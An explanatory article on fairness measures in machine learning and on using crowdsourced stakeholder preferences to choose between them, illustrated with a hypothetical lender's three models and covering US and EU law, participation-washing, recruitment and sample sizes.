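# Using Crowdsourced Stakeholder Preferences to Guide Bias Mitigation in Machine Learning

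## Fairness measures, bias mitigation and the reasons for asking people

Bias mitigation means changing a machine-learning model, its training data or its outputs so that its decisions treat groups of people less unequally. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use such models to sort people, and a model that learns from past decisions can pick up the prejudices in them. Researchers have proposed more than twenty measures of unfairness. Improving a model on one measure often makes it worse on another, or less accurate, so someone, usually an AI specialist, has to decide which measure matters most and how much loss to accept in return for an improvement. A smaller group of researchers leaves this decision to a crowd of stakeholders, meaning anyone who uses, runs or regulates the model or is affected by its decisions, and builds their answers into the model.

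A hypothetical lender has 200 applicants, 100 in group A and 100 in group B. The groups differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or age for which the law restricts unequal treatment. In group A, 60 people would repay a loan and 40 would default. In group B, 30 would repay and 70 would default. The lender cannot know in advance who would repay, but has three candidate models that predict this from the applicants' records.

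| | Accepted in group A | Accepted in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 54 repayers, 8 defaulters | 21 repayers, 7 defaulters |
| Model 2 | 48 repayers, 6 defaulters | 24 repayers, 12 defaulters |
| Model 3 | 42 repayers, 3 defaulters | 27 repayers, 18 defaulters |

Each model makes 90 loans, so the models differ only in who gets one. Accuracy is the share of the 200 decisions that are correct, meaning that a repayer is accepted or a defaulter is refused. Model 1 accepts 75 repayers and refuses 95 defaulters, so 170 of its decisions (85%) are correct. Model 2 makes 164 correct decisions (82%) and Model 3 makes 158 (79%).

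### Measuring fairness between groups

Group fairness measures compare rates across groups, regardless of which individuals those rates come from. The simplest rate to compare is the acceptance rate. The demographic parity ratio (DPR) divides the lowest group acceptance rate by the highest, so 1 means parity. Model 1 accepts 28% of group B and 62% of group A, for a DPR of 0.45. Model 2 accepts 36% and 54%, for a DPR of 0.67. Model 3 accepts 45% of each group, for a DPR of 1.00.

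Many practitioners treat a DPR of 0.8 as the pass mark. The number comes from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule, which counts a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, 2026). The rule concerns evidence in hiring and does not legally define fair lending. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) objects to equating the rule with disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral-looking practice that harms one group more than others. Its survey of fairness software describes a data scientist who found no recommended threshold in Microsoft's toolkit, Fairlearn, then found 80% in IBM's and used that.

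A more basic problem, as *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) points out, is that a lender can satisfy demographic parity by accepting creditworthy people in one group and carelessly chosen people in the other, so long as the percentages match. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect model whenever the groups differ in the outcome. A model that made no mistakes would accept 60 people in A and 30 in B, for a DPR of 0.50, which is worse than Model 2's.

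Their alternative, equal opportunity, requires only that people who would repay get loans at the same rate in both groups. That rate is the true-positive rate (TPR), and the gap between groups is the equal opportunity difference (EOD), where 0 is parity. Model 1 accepts 54 of 60 repayers in A (0.90) and 21 of 30 in B (0.70), so its EOD is 0.20. Model 2 accepts 0.80 of the repayers in each group, so its EOD is 0. Model 3 has rates of 0.70 and 0.90, so the gap is again 0.20, but group B now has the advantage. Researchers commonly report the gap without its sign, which makes Models 1 and 3 look equally unfair, although an applicant would probably want to know which group has the advantage.

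Equalised odds is stricter because it also compares the false-positive rate (FPR), which here is the share of defaulters who get a loan. The average odds difference (AOD) is the mean of the TPR gap and the FPR gap. In Model 1, the FPR is 8 out of 40 in A (0.20) and 7 out of 70 in B (0.10). The TPR gap is 0.20 and the FPR gap is 0.10, so the AOD is 0.15. Model 2 has FPRs of 0.15 in A and 0.17 in B, and an AOD of 0.01. Model 3 has FPRs of 0.075 in A and 0.257 in B, and an AOD of 0.19.

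Papers differ even on this definition. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) averages the two gaps and then takes the absolute value, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the first paper, takes the absolute values before averaging. A model with gaps of +0.10 and −0.10 scores 0 under the first formula and 0.10 under the second. Each of the lender's three models happens to get the same score under both.

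### Fairness to individuals

All these rates could be acceptable even if two nearly identical applicants got opposite answers. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) therefore proposed individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar treatment. Its version starts from a distance between every pair of people, from 0 for identical to 1 for wholly different, and requires that the model's treatment of them differ by no more than that distance. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of a loan may differ by at most ten percentage points.

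The approach therefore depends on how the distance between people is defined. Someone must decide, for example, whether a nurse with irregular shifts is similar to a clerk on the same annual income. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that this is one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They want the distance to be public and open to discussion, and expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it.

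Many researchers use consistency, a measure that anyone with the applicants' records can compute. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) introduced it. In its usual form, it compares each applicant's decision (1 for a loan, 0 for a refusal) with the share of the k most similar other applicants who got a loan. The score is 1 minus the average absolute difference across all applicants. If an applicant gets a loan and four of their five nearest neighbours do too, the difference is 0.2. A score near 1 means that similar applicants mostly get the same decision. A model that accepts everybody also scores 1, so consistency is not very informative on its own. The lender can't calculate it from the counts above, because they don't include individual records.

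*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a third kind of fairness, counterfactual fairness, which requires a decision to have the same probability in the actual world and in one where the person belonged to a different group. In that other world, everything that group membership causes changes too, while the person's other background circumstances stay the same. The paper gives the example of a car insurer that prices by colour because aggressive drivers, who have more accidents, tend to like red cars. Members of one racial group also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so the insurer will overcharge them if it leaves race out of its data. Removing the protected attribute therefore makes the model unfair. In a simple linear model, including race alongside colour corrects this, because the model can then separate taste from aggression.

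This definition requires a causal model of how group membership, the other data and the outcome are related, and the data alone are rarely enough to determine that model. However, it also reveals a weakness in the group measures EOD and AOD, which treat the recorded outcome as correct. Where police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents are arrested more often for the same conduct, and a model that is fair relative to arrest records reproduces that difference.

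### Why the measures conflict

Suppose the lender wants two things that both sound like minimum standards. Creditworthy people should have the same chance of a loan in each group, which is the true positive rate (TPR), and the same share of accepted people should repay in each group, which is the positive predictive value (PPV). Suppose also that TPR and PPV are both 0.8.

In group A the model then accepts 48 of the 60 repayers. If those 48 are to make up 80% of the people it accepts, it must accept 60 people, of whom 12 default. That is 12 of the 40 defaulters in the group, an FPR of 0.30. In group B it accepts 24 of 30 repayers and 30 people altogether, so 6 of the 70 defaulters slip through and the FPR is 0.09. The lender had no say in either figure. In general, with p for the share of a group who would repay,

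FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, the ratio of their FPRs equals the ratio of their values of p/(1−p). Here those values are 1.5 for group A and 0.43 for group B, so a defaulter in A is 3.5 times as likely to get a loan as a defaulter in B. Equalising the FPRs would require unequal PPVs or unequal TPRs. Model 2 nearly satisfies equalised odds, but its PPV differs between the groups, with 89% of the people it accepts in group A repaying, against 67% in group B.

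Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set out this identity to explain a public dispute over COMPAS, a reoffending risk score used in US courts. ProPublica journalists had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were rated high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. In the data, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those rates, both claims could be true, and if Northpointe's was true, some imbalance of the kind ProPublica found had to exist.

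Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for models that give each person a probability. They considered three conditions. A score of, say, 0.7 must mean a 70% chance of a positive outcome in each group, and the average score must be the same in each group, both for people who turn out positive and for people who turn out negative. A model can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates (equal values of p).

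Demographic parity also conflicts with equalised odds. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) studies this pair. In the lender example, if both groups have the same TPR and FPR, the acceptance rate is 0.6 × TPR + 0.4 × FPR in A and 0.3 × TPR + 0.7 × FPR in B. The two are equal only when TPR equals FPR, which means the model accepts defaulters at the same rate as repayers and distinguishes them no better than chance. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the analysis from such pairs to every finite checklist of fairness criteria.

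Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. The theorems concern exact equality, which few lenders need. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and Drushchak, 2023) shows that slightly looser criteria allow many models to satisfy supposedly incompatible measures. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real-world datasets in which the measures often conflicted less than the theory implied. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version of their theorem, but it becomes restrictive as the tolerance shrinks towards zero, and a tolerance of a few percentage points still allows some models to satisfy the measures.

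The identity implies that the conflict is mild when the model is very accurate or the groups have similar base rates, and severe otherwise. It is severe for the lender, whose accuracies are around 80% and whose base rates are 30 points apart. If the PPV rose from 0.8 to 0.95 and the TPR stayed at 0.8, the FPRs would fall to 0.06 and 0.02. Their ratio would still be 3.5, but the gap between them would shrink from 21 points to less than 5, which many people would accept.

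### Mitigation before, during and after training

In *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) sorted 341 publications on bias mitigation by the stage at which the method is applied. They counted 123 that change the training data, 212 that change the training process and 56 that change the model's outputs, with some publications in more than one category. The choice of method depends partly on what a developer can access. For instance, a bank that buys a finished model from a supplier may be able to work only with the model's outputs.

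Methods that act before training alter the data. Reweighting gives more weight to records from under-represented groups. "Massaging" changes the labels. It ranks people in the disadvantaged group who have negative labels by how promising they look, then relabels the most promising as positive until the groups have equal shares of positive labels. With the lender's figures, this would mean marking 30 defaulters in group B as repayers. Relabelling is easier to defend when the label records a past human decision, such as a loan officer's refusal, than when it records an actual default.

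During training, a developer can change the model's objective. Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to predict the protected attribute from the first model's predictions, and trains the first to predict well while making the second less accurate. Zemel and colleagues instead minimised a weighted sum, L = A_z·L_z + A_x·L_x + A_y·L_y. The three L terms measure disparity between groups, information lost from the applicants' records, and prediction error. The A terms are weights, which they tuned on validation data. Stakeholders' priorities could be used to set these weights, since combining several objectives into one number (scalarisation) always requires somebody to supply them.

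Post-processing leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts its decisions. Hardt and colleagues do this by setting a separate cut-off score for each group. They tested the method on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, for a hypothetical lender that profits from lending to similar borrowers only if at least 82% of them do not default. A single cut-off for all races kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Choosing demographic parity over equal opportunity would thus cost this lender 23 percentage points of its maximum profit. Post-processing needs no retraining, but it openly holds people to different cut-offs by group, which the law may not allow.

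Bias mitigation can also harm applicants. Chen and colleagues ran eight mitigation methods on 44 prediction tasks with tabular data, the kind that lenders hold. Acceptance rates for the disadvantaged group rose by a large margin in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, depending on the method, and fell by a large margin for the advantaged group in 31.3% to 62.5%. Applying the best method to the disadvantaged group alone avoided most of the harm but slightly raised the overall acceptance rate. A lender with money for exactly 90 loans cannot accept more applicants. Moving from Model 1 to Model 3 gives loans to six more repayers in group B and twelve fewer in group A.

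Li and colleagues compared eight of these methods with eight newer ones that describe each applicant in words and ask a large language model, mainly GPT-4o-mini, for the prediction. The older methods did 48% to 60% better on the fairness measures and 11% better on accuracy, and the gap persisted with stronger language models. Earlier studies had favoured the language models largely because they used test sets with equal numbers from each group and outcome, unlike real pools of applicants.

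### Models that no other model beats

Mitigation typically leaves a developer with a range of models. The developer can discard some of them because another available model is better on at least one measure and no worse on the rest. The models that remain are called Pareto-optimal.

| | Accuracy | DPR (1 is parity) | EOD (0 is parity) | AOD (0 is parity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 85% | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
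| Model 2 | 82% | 0.67 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Model 3 | 79% | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Model 1 is the most accurate, Model 2 has the smallest EOD and AOD, and Model 3 has the best DPR. Each model is better than each of the others on at least one measure, so all three are Pareto-optimal. If DPR were left out, Model 3 would no longer be Pareto-optimal, because Model 2 is more accurate and has smaller EOD and AOD. Selecting the fairness measures is therefore already part of choosing a model.

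### Why ask people

Mathematics alone does not determine which of the three to use. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly make no recommendation on how to handle conflicts between definitions. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) introduced IBM's toolkit in *AI Fairness 360*. They offer more than 71 measures of bias because, they say, no single one suits every context, and they tell users to choose by subject expertise and "worldview". But a developer's worldview is one among many, and there is no obvious reason why it should determine other people's access to loans.

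The choice of model in the example affects each stakeholder's interests. A creditworthy applicant in group A has a 90% chance of a loan under Model 1 and 70% under Model 3, while a creditworthy applicant in group B has a 70% chance under Model 1 and 90% under Model 3. The lender takes on 15 defaulters with Model 1, 18 with Model 2 and 21 with Model 3. A regulator who audits acceptance rates would see a problem in the first two models and none in the third.

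Real groups also disagree about fairness, and not only out of self-interest. Nakao and Yokota (2023), in *Stakeholder-in-the-Loop Fair Decisions*, describe workshops on loan decisions in which only the data scientists needed information on sensitive attributes, while the loan officers wanted to flag attributes they thought should not affect the decision. Nakao and Yokota conclude that the data scientists equate fairness with the absence of discriminatory bias, and the loan officers with decisions that match their own experience. That is a lot to infer from requests about a user interface, but it agrees with other work. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *EARN Fairness*, cite research on child-protection decisions in which some participants preferred equalised odds and others demographic parity. Luo and colleagues warn that if specialists choose the fairness measure alone, they may certify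 a model as fair only for the people concerned to reject it.

One objection to asking people is that most have never heard of a false-positive rate. Another is that a majority may prefer a model that hurts a minority. Luo and colleagues addressed the first by explaining eight measures to 18 people without AI training and having them negotiate over a credit model. The results are encouraging, but the study was small. The second objection is a reason to set legal limits before anyone votes. Neither objection gives specialists a stronger claim to make the choice, and the findings on disagreement suggest that asking only one kind of stakeholder is not enough.

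A project that asks people about fairness has seven steps. First, it sets the scope by deciding which questions are open and which the law already settles. Second, it recruits people to answer the open questions. Third, it asks them either to choose between models like the three above or to mark single decisions as fair or unfair. Fourth, it uses the choices to estimate each person's preference weights, which are how much each measure matters to them relative to the others; marks can serve as training examples. Fifth, it combines conflicting answers using an aggregation rule, a procedure for turning many people's preferences into one. Sixth, it optimises for the result by training a new model or selecting among existing ones. Seventh, it tests whether the finished model is better, both on applicants it has not seen and in the judgment of people who had no part in building it.

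## Deciding what stakeholders may settle and whom to ask

Before a lender asks stakeholders to choose between the three models, it has to decide which questions their answers will settle and whom to ask. Either decision can determine the result in advance. If the questionnaire leaves out Model 3, nobody can vote for equal acceptance rates, and if only loan officers fill it in, refused applicants have no say.

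Stakeholder preferences are a reasonable guide on questions where informed people disagree and the law allows more than one answer. Two such questions are which fairness measure to use and how much accuracy to give up for it. For instance, moving from Model 1 to Model 2 closes the gap in equal opportunity but leads to six more wrong decisions in every 200.

A majority of respondents cannot release a lender from its legal duties. A survey that makes people pick between Models 1, 2 and 3 also can't settle whether the lender should use a model at all, because they can't answer "none of them". The lender could then report their answers as support for automated lending.

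### The law in the United States

US lenders have more freedom over fairness measures than they had a year ago. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), first passed in 1974, bans lending discrimination based on race, sex, age and several other characteristics. From 1977 its regulations also recognised disparate impact, so a lender could break the law unintentionally if a practice had unequal effects and no legitimate business reason. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is now responsible for those regulations, removed this liability in its rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), effective from July.

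The CFPB argues that the Act contains no language about effects and that the old regulations relied solely on congressional reports. Those reports were fairly clear, though. A Senate committee wrote in a 1976 report, which the CFPB quotes, that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from one of the organisations representing them). The headline of Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* indicates that theirs is the second such suit, so the legal position may change again.

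For now, the rule gives stakeholders more outcomes to choose from but restricts how the lender may achieve them. If the gap between Model 1's acceptance rates comes from neutral inputs such as income, the lender has no duty under the CFPB's current reading of ECOA to justify or shrink the gap, so stakeholders could vote for any of the three models. The lender would then have to build the winning model lawfully. Its scoring system may use age, provided that it does not count against older applicants, but no other protected characteristic. This rules out separate cut-off scores for men and women, as well as adding race to a model to correct for the other inputs, the remedy in the example of the car insurer and the red cars.

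A lender still breaks the law if it designs or applies neutral-looking inputs as proxies, intending to advantage or disadvantage people by group. Read literally, this could apply to a lender that picks its variables in order to accept more of group B, as some bias mitigation does. For-profit lenders also can no longer restrict a special credit programme by race, colour, national origin or sex, so stakeholders can't choose to help group B through such a programme and leave the main model unchanged.

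Employers and landlords can leave less to stakeholders than lenders can. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims in employment and housing, as the CFPB acknowledges, but has never ruled on whether ECOA allows them. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as possible, but an executive order can't repeal a statute, and individuals can still sue. If the three models ranked job applicants instead of borrowers, Models 1 and 2 would both fall below the four-fifths mark. An employer using either one would have to show that it was job-related and necessary to the business, and stakeholders' preference for it would not be enough. State law can add duties. New Jersey, for example, keeps disparate-impact liability in its own law, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*.

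### The law in the European Union

The EU's AI Act bans some systems and sets requirements for others that it classes as high-risk. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Stakeholders therefore cannot decide whether the banned systems should exist. For instance, an employer may not use software that infers its staff's emotions at work, even if the staff vote for it, unless the purpose is medical or concerns safety.

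Systems that assess people's credit or select job applicants are high-risk under the Act. The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For high-risk systems under product-safety laws, such as those in medical devices and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028, which *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, also gives. Once the duties apply, providers will have to examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and design their systems so that people can oversee them. Stakeholders will then be unable to decide against checking for bias, but they can still choose between DPR and EOD because the Act prescribes no particular fairness measure.

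Older EU directives still apply to lenders during the postponement. They ban indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, by race and sex in access to goods and services. At work, the ban covers a longer list of characteristics, including age. A lender with a gap like Model 1's between men and women would need an objective justification for it, and a favourable vote is unlikely to count as one.

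The law also affects which measures a lender can calculate, because EU data-protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and health. The Omnibus extends the permission to process such data for detecting and correcting bias, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Without that permission, the lender couldn't measure parity between ethnic groups, so there would be little point in asking people how much they value it.

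| | What the law takes off the ballot | What stakeholders can still weigh |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer credit | Protected characteristics other than age as inputs; proxies meant to help or hurt a group | Any fairness measure and any loss of accuracy, by lawful methods |
| US hiring | Intentional unequal treatment; gaps in outcomes that the employer can't justify | Models whose gaps the employer can justify |
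| EU credit and hiring, before 2 December 2027 | Banned systems; unjustified indirect discrimination; unlawful use of sensitive data | The fairness measure and the loss of accuracy, within those limits |
| EU credit and hiring, from 2 December 2027 | The same, plus any choice to skip the high-risk duties | The same |

### The San Francisco schools case

Preferences may be a poor basis for a decision even on questions that the law leaves open. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) argues this using the example of public school assignment in San Francisco. Families ranked as many of the city's 72 elementary schools as they liked, and from 2011 a matching algorithm assigned places to satisfy those rankings as far as possible. When a school had too few places, certain children had priority, such as those with an older sibling there, and a lottery broke ties.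 The district wanted diverse classrooms and fairer access to good schools, but segregation got worse, and in 2018 the school board voted to redesign the system. Robertson and Salehi interviewed parents, studied the district's policy documents, and concluded that systems built on preferences make three assumptions, all of which failed in San Francisco.

One assumption is that people have fixed preferences over the available options. The parents Robertson and Salehi interviewed had formed theirs from school tours, scattered websites and advice from friends. White, well-off parents acknowledged that their peers strongly favoured a small set of "best" schools, which were often the schools with more white, well-off pupils. Many parents struggled to make a list, then firmly defended it as the best reflection of their child's interests. Robertson and Salehi don't report how many parents they spoke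 to, but *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) also gives evidence that priorities change. It includes an interview with a practitioner who was building a system to allocate resources. People who had begun by wanting resources near their own homes started to wonder, as they compared pairs of options, whether poverty and income should count too. If such changes reflect learning rather than fickleness, as they seem to, a lender should let people practise and revise their answers, and should trust the later ones more.

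Another assumption, that preferences capture everything relevant about what people need, can fail. A family without a car, in a city with few school bus routes, may rank a nearby school first because it can't reach a better one. Its ranking would look the same if the family loved the school. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted high-quality programmes in poorer neighbourhoods, so that children could get a good education without leaving their communities. No ranking of the existing schools could express that. A loan applicant might similarly want the lender to consider years of rent paid on time, but none of the three models uses that information.

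Robertson and Salehi give strong evidence against the remaining assumption, that satisfying more individual preferences is better for the group. Even if every child in San Francisco had got their first choice of school, the schools would have stayed heavily segregated. The district gave priority to children from areas with the lowest-performing schools, and most of those eligible got their first choice, but many still enrolled in under-served schools.

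This last point applies least to fairness measures. San Francisco asked families where they wanted to send their own child, not whether they wanted integrated schools, whereas a question about DPR concerns the rule for everybody. Such a question resembles one of Robertson and Salehi's remedies, which is to let families express preferences about the system's parameters, such as the order of the priority categories, as well as about schools. The objections about shifting preferences and missing options apply fully to lending. Robertson and Salehi also write that collecting preferences can build trust when stakeholders have relatively equal power and resources, which a bank and a refused applicant clearly don't have.

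### Participation washing and one-off surveys

A lender could also run a survey mainly to look democratic. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this danger "participation-washing" and compare it to international development projects that manufactured the consent of local communities. They describe consultation as short projects in which designers ask people for their views but keep control of the result. Some cities require participation workshops before they approve a building, and these can become performances in which the experts ignore what people tell them. Sloane and colleagues favour participation as justice, a long partnership for mutual benefit. In such a partnership, communities help to determine "if and how a model should be built" (*Participation in the age of foundation models*, 2024).

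Most crowdsourced fairness surveys are consultation by this standard. They can also be work. People who click through reCAPTCHA tests or label images improve commercial models, often without pay or acknowledgement, and someone who marks loan decisions as fair or unfair supplies training data in much the same way. Sloane and colleagues ask for consent, a way to opt out and fair compensation. They accept short consultations if organisers design them for the particular setting and revisit them. They argue from examples and don't estimate how often participation is only for show. A lender can easily test itself by trying to name a survey result that would make it drop its preferred model, and if it can't, it has no reason to run the survey.

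The timing of surveys causes a separate problem. *From Preference Elicitation to Participatory ML* (Feffer, Skirpan and colleagues, 2023) examines the leap from structured preference questions to participatory design and proposes ten axes for judging how non-technical people take part. Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025), in *A Participatory Learning Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making*, summarise its criticism as being that participation often stops at a static collection of preferences, which never becomes part of how an organisation makes decisions and governs the system. Stakeholders who accept a three-point loss of accuracy to move from Model 1 to Model 2 have judged only those two models. If the lender retrains next year and the same improvement requires a ten-point loss, it doesn't know whether they would still accept it.

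Answers collected in one place may not apply in another either. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) cites a finding that Swiss residents' preferences about the ethics of self-driving cars differed from those of people in other countries. It also observes that few papers on collecting preferences deal with stakeholders whose values conflict, and suggests that such projects may need channels for debate and reconciliation, which a questionnaire that people fill in alone does not provide.

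Vineis and colleagues argue that participation suited to its context is slow and hard to repeat elsewhere, which limits how widely it is used. Their framework learns to score each stakeholder's satisfaction with each possible decision, then looks for a compromise. It accepts scores provided by stakeholders as well as scores synthesised by a developer. Synthetic scores are useful for testing software, but a lender that used only these would not have consulted any stakeholders.

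### The alternative to asking

If the lender drops the survey, somebody still has to pick a model. Often a developer will optimise accuracy because the software does so by default, and end up with Model 1 without noticing that there was a choice. According to the Stanford course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, every technical choice in learning from preferences is also a choice about values, which people cannot avoid making, consciously or not. Designers also typically have far more power over a system than the people it affects, according to *Participatory Approaches to Machine Learning*, a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML.

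This is a good answer to people who would rather leave fairness to specialists, but a weaker answer to the charge of participation washing. A developer who chooses Model 1 without consulting anyone has to take responsibility for it, while one who chooses it after a badly designed survey can blame the public. The survey is an improvement only if it can change the outcome and outsiders can see whether it did. Before the survey, a lender could publish which points are fixed and the law behind them. It could also include "none of these" as an answer with space to explain, commit to giving reasons if it departs from the result, and repeat the survey when the models change.

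Robertson and Salehi want something similar. They call preferences a useful signal, but also ask for public deliberation and for tools that show families a policy's effects in advance. In 2014 Matt Kasman, then a doctoral student, showed decision-makers in San Francisco's school district simulations of a proposal to give local children higher priority than children from underserved neighbourhoods. The simulations indicated that the proposal would hinder fair access, and the policymakers rejected it. Parents never had such a tool. The lender could offer something equivalent with little effort, by telling people that Model 3 refuses 18 of the 60 creditworthy applicants in group A and Model 1 refuses only 6.

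### Four ways to recruit

The simplest way to decide whom to ask is to list the roles people play. Nakao and Yokota name four: experts inside the organisation, such as engineers and loan officers; direct recipients of its decisions; indirect recipients, such as a borrower's business partners; and regulators. The list includes people a developer might forget. In job matching, for example, a placement agency earns a commission when a candidate gets hired, so it shares the candidate's interest in avoiding wrongful rejections. A medical insurer would mainly want to avoid false diagnoses of illness, because it pays for the treatment.

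Grouping stakeholders by role can also hide their most important disagreement. Creditworthy applicants in groups A and B are all direct recipients, but a move from Model 1 to Model 3 helps those in B and harms those in A. A panel with one seat for "applicants" would leave out one side of that conflict. The lender needs to include both groups, and preferably people it has refused as well as customers.

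Affected people know things that others don't, such as the consequences of a refusal, but they are also the hardest to recruit. Refused applicants have little reason to help the lender, and the lender has no record of people who never applied because they expected a refusal. Robertson and Salehi point to time, transport and childcare as barriers, so an unpaid evening workshop will favour people with free evenings. Paying participants and keeping the task short both help. The creators of a food-donation algorithm managed to involve donors, volunteers and recipient organisations, but the service's users already knew it.

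A representative sample of the public suits a system that a public body runs with public money, since everyone pays for it and anyone might be subject to its decisions. Such a sample is less clearly suited to a private lender. Most people in the sample will never apply to that lender, and small groups are included only in proportion to their size. A sample can match the population on age, sex and region and still include very few people who have ever been refused credit.

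Paid crowd workers are the easiest to find. Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small paid tasks, can supply hundreds of them quickly. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) describes a study that recruited participants there to compare policies for prioritising COVID-19 patients, using real data from the United Kingdom. The study tested whether carefully chosen questions reveal preferences better than random ones. Crowd workers are adequate for that purpose, but their answers are poor evidence of what British patients or doctors want. Similarly, in lending, crowd workers can show that a questionnaire is confusing, but the lender shouldn't treat their votes as its applicants' votes.

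Wherever participants come from, somebody should check that they are who they say they are. In *Stakeholder Participation in AI Auditing*, Yokota and Nakao (2025) warn that malicious participants could submit false feedback to manipulate a model at the expense of particular groups. An anonymous online form where people tick "loan applicant" gives little protection against this.

### Imagined roles and real money

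Researchers often skip recruitment by role and ask people to imagine a situation. In one crowdsourcing survey, 837 people compared models for a hypothetical job-matching system. Yokota and Nakao built a working tool for predicting credit default in which credit officers, card users and auditors each mark decisions from their own perspective, but they leave trials with actual stakeholders in real-world settings to future studies. People who play a refused applicant have lost nothing and may be more generous or more careless than someone who needed the loan.

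*Fairness Preferences, Actual and Hypothetical* (Peng, Naecker and colleagues, 2020) proposes an experiment to measure this difference. It would pay 1,000 MTurk workers a base rate, and possibly a bonus, to transcribe handwriting for an hour. The workers would then choose between pairs of rules for dividing the bonus, which could be based on how much they had transcribed and how well. Half would vote hypothetically. The other half would know that one of their votes, picked at random, would take effect, which gives them a reason to answer truthfully. Within each half, 250 workers would see only the rules, and 250 would also see how each rule would affect payments across the group, such as the lowest, highest and average amounts.

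Suppose two workers share a bonus of $10, and one has transcribed 80 lines and the other 20. An equal split gives each $5, while payment by the line gives them $8 and $2. Choosing the equal split costs the faster worker $3 in a real vote but nothing in a hypothetical one. If many fast workers switched to payment by the line once money was involved, surveys about imaginary loans would be hard to trust, but if few did, these cheap surveys would be more credible. Peng and colleagues also planned to train a statistical model to predict real choices from hypothetical ones, so that a company could correct survey answers before deploying anything.

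The rules for pay correspond to fairness measures for models: pay that doesn't depend on group membership corresponds to demographic parity, and equal pay across groups for the same labour corresponds to equal opportunity. Peng and colleagues show that the impossibility results for fairness measures also apply to pay. They don't claim that views about pay transfer directly to other settings, and voting on a $10 bonus is very different from deciding who gets a mortgage.

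They published the design without any results, and it is unclear whether they ran the experiment. The design could have detected only fairly large effects. With 250 people in each cell and opinion evenly divided, two cells can differ by almost nine percentage points by chance alone. Comparing all 500 hypothetical voters with all 500 real ones would reduce that to about six.

Real stakes also change what a vote measures. The fast worker's vote for payment by the line shows what benefits them, which may not be what they think is fair. An imagined role can make people more impartial, because they don't know whether the rule would help them. A lender might reasonably want votes from affected people to learn who stands to lose, and votes from people with less at stake to learn which losses seem acceptable. It should record the two separately.

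### How many people it takes to see a minority view

Suppose that 3% of the lender's applicants hold a view that nobody else shares, such as that no gain in accuracy justifies treating similar people differently. If the lender picks n applicants at random from a large pool, the probability that none of them holds the view is 0.97ⁿ. Luo and colleagues' study of negotiation over a credit model had 18 participants. A workshop of that size, picked at random, would have a 58% chance of missing the view completely.

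| What the lender wants | People it must ask |
|---|---|
| A 95% chance of at least one person with the view | 99 |
| A 95% chance of at least five | 303 |
| A 95% chance of at least ten | about 520 |
| An estimate of the 3% share to within one point either way, with 95% confidence | about 1,120 |

A single dissenting answer is hard to tell from a careless one. If 6% of respondents click at random on a question with two possible answers, about half of them will choose the minority's answer, which can make a rare view appear to have almost twice its real support. Asking five such questions helps, because a random clicker has only a one in 32 chance of giving the minority's answer to all five, while someone who holds the view should give it nearly every time.

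Learning in any detail what the minority wants takes far more people. A random sample of 837 would contain about 25 members of the minority. If the lender asked those 25 a further question and they split evenly, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points. To halve that margin, the lender would need 96 of them, which would require a total sample of about 3,200.

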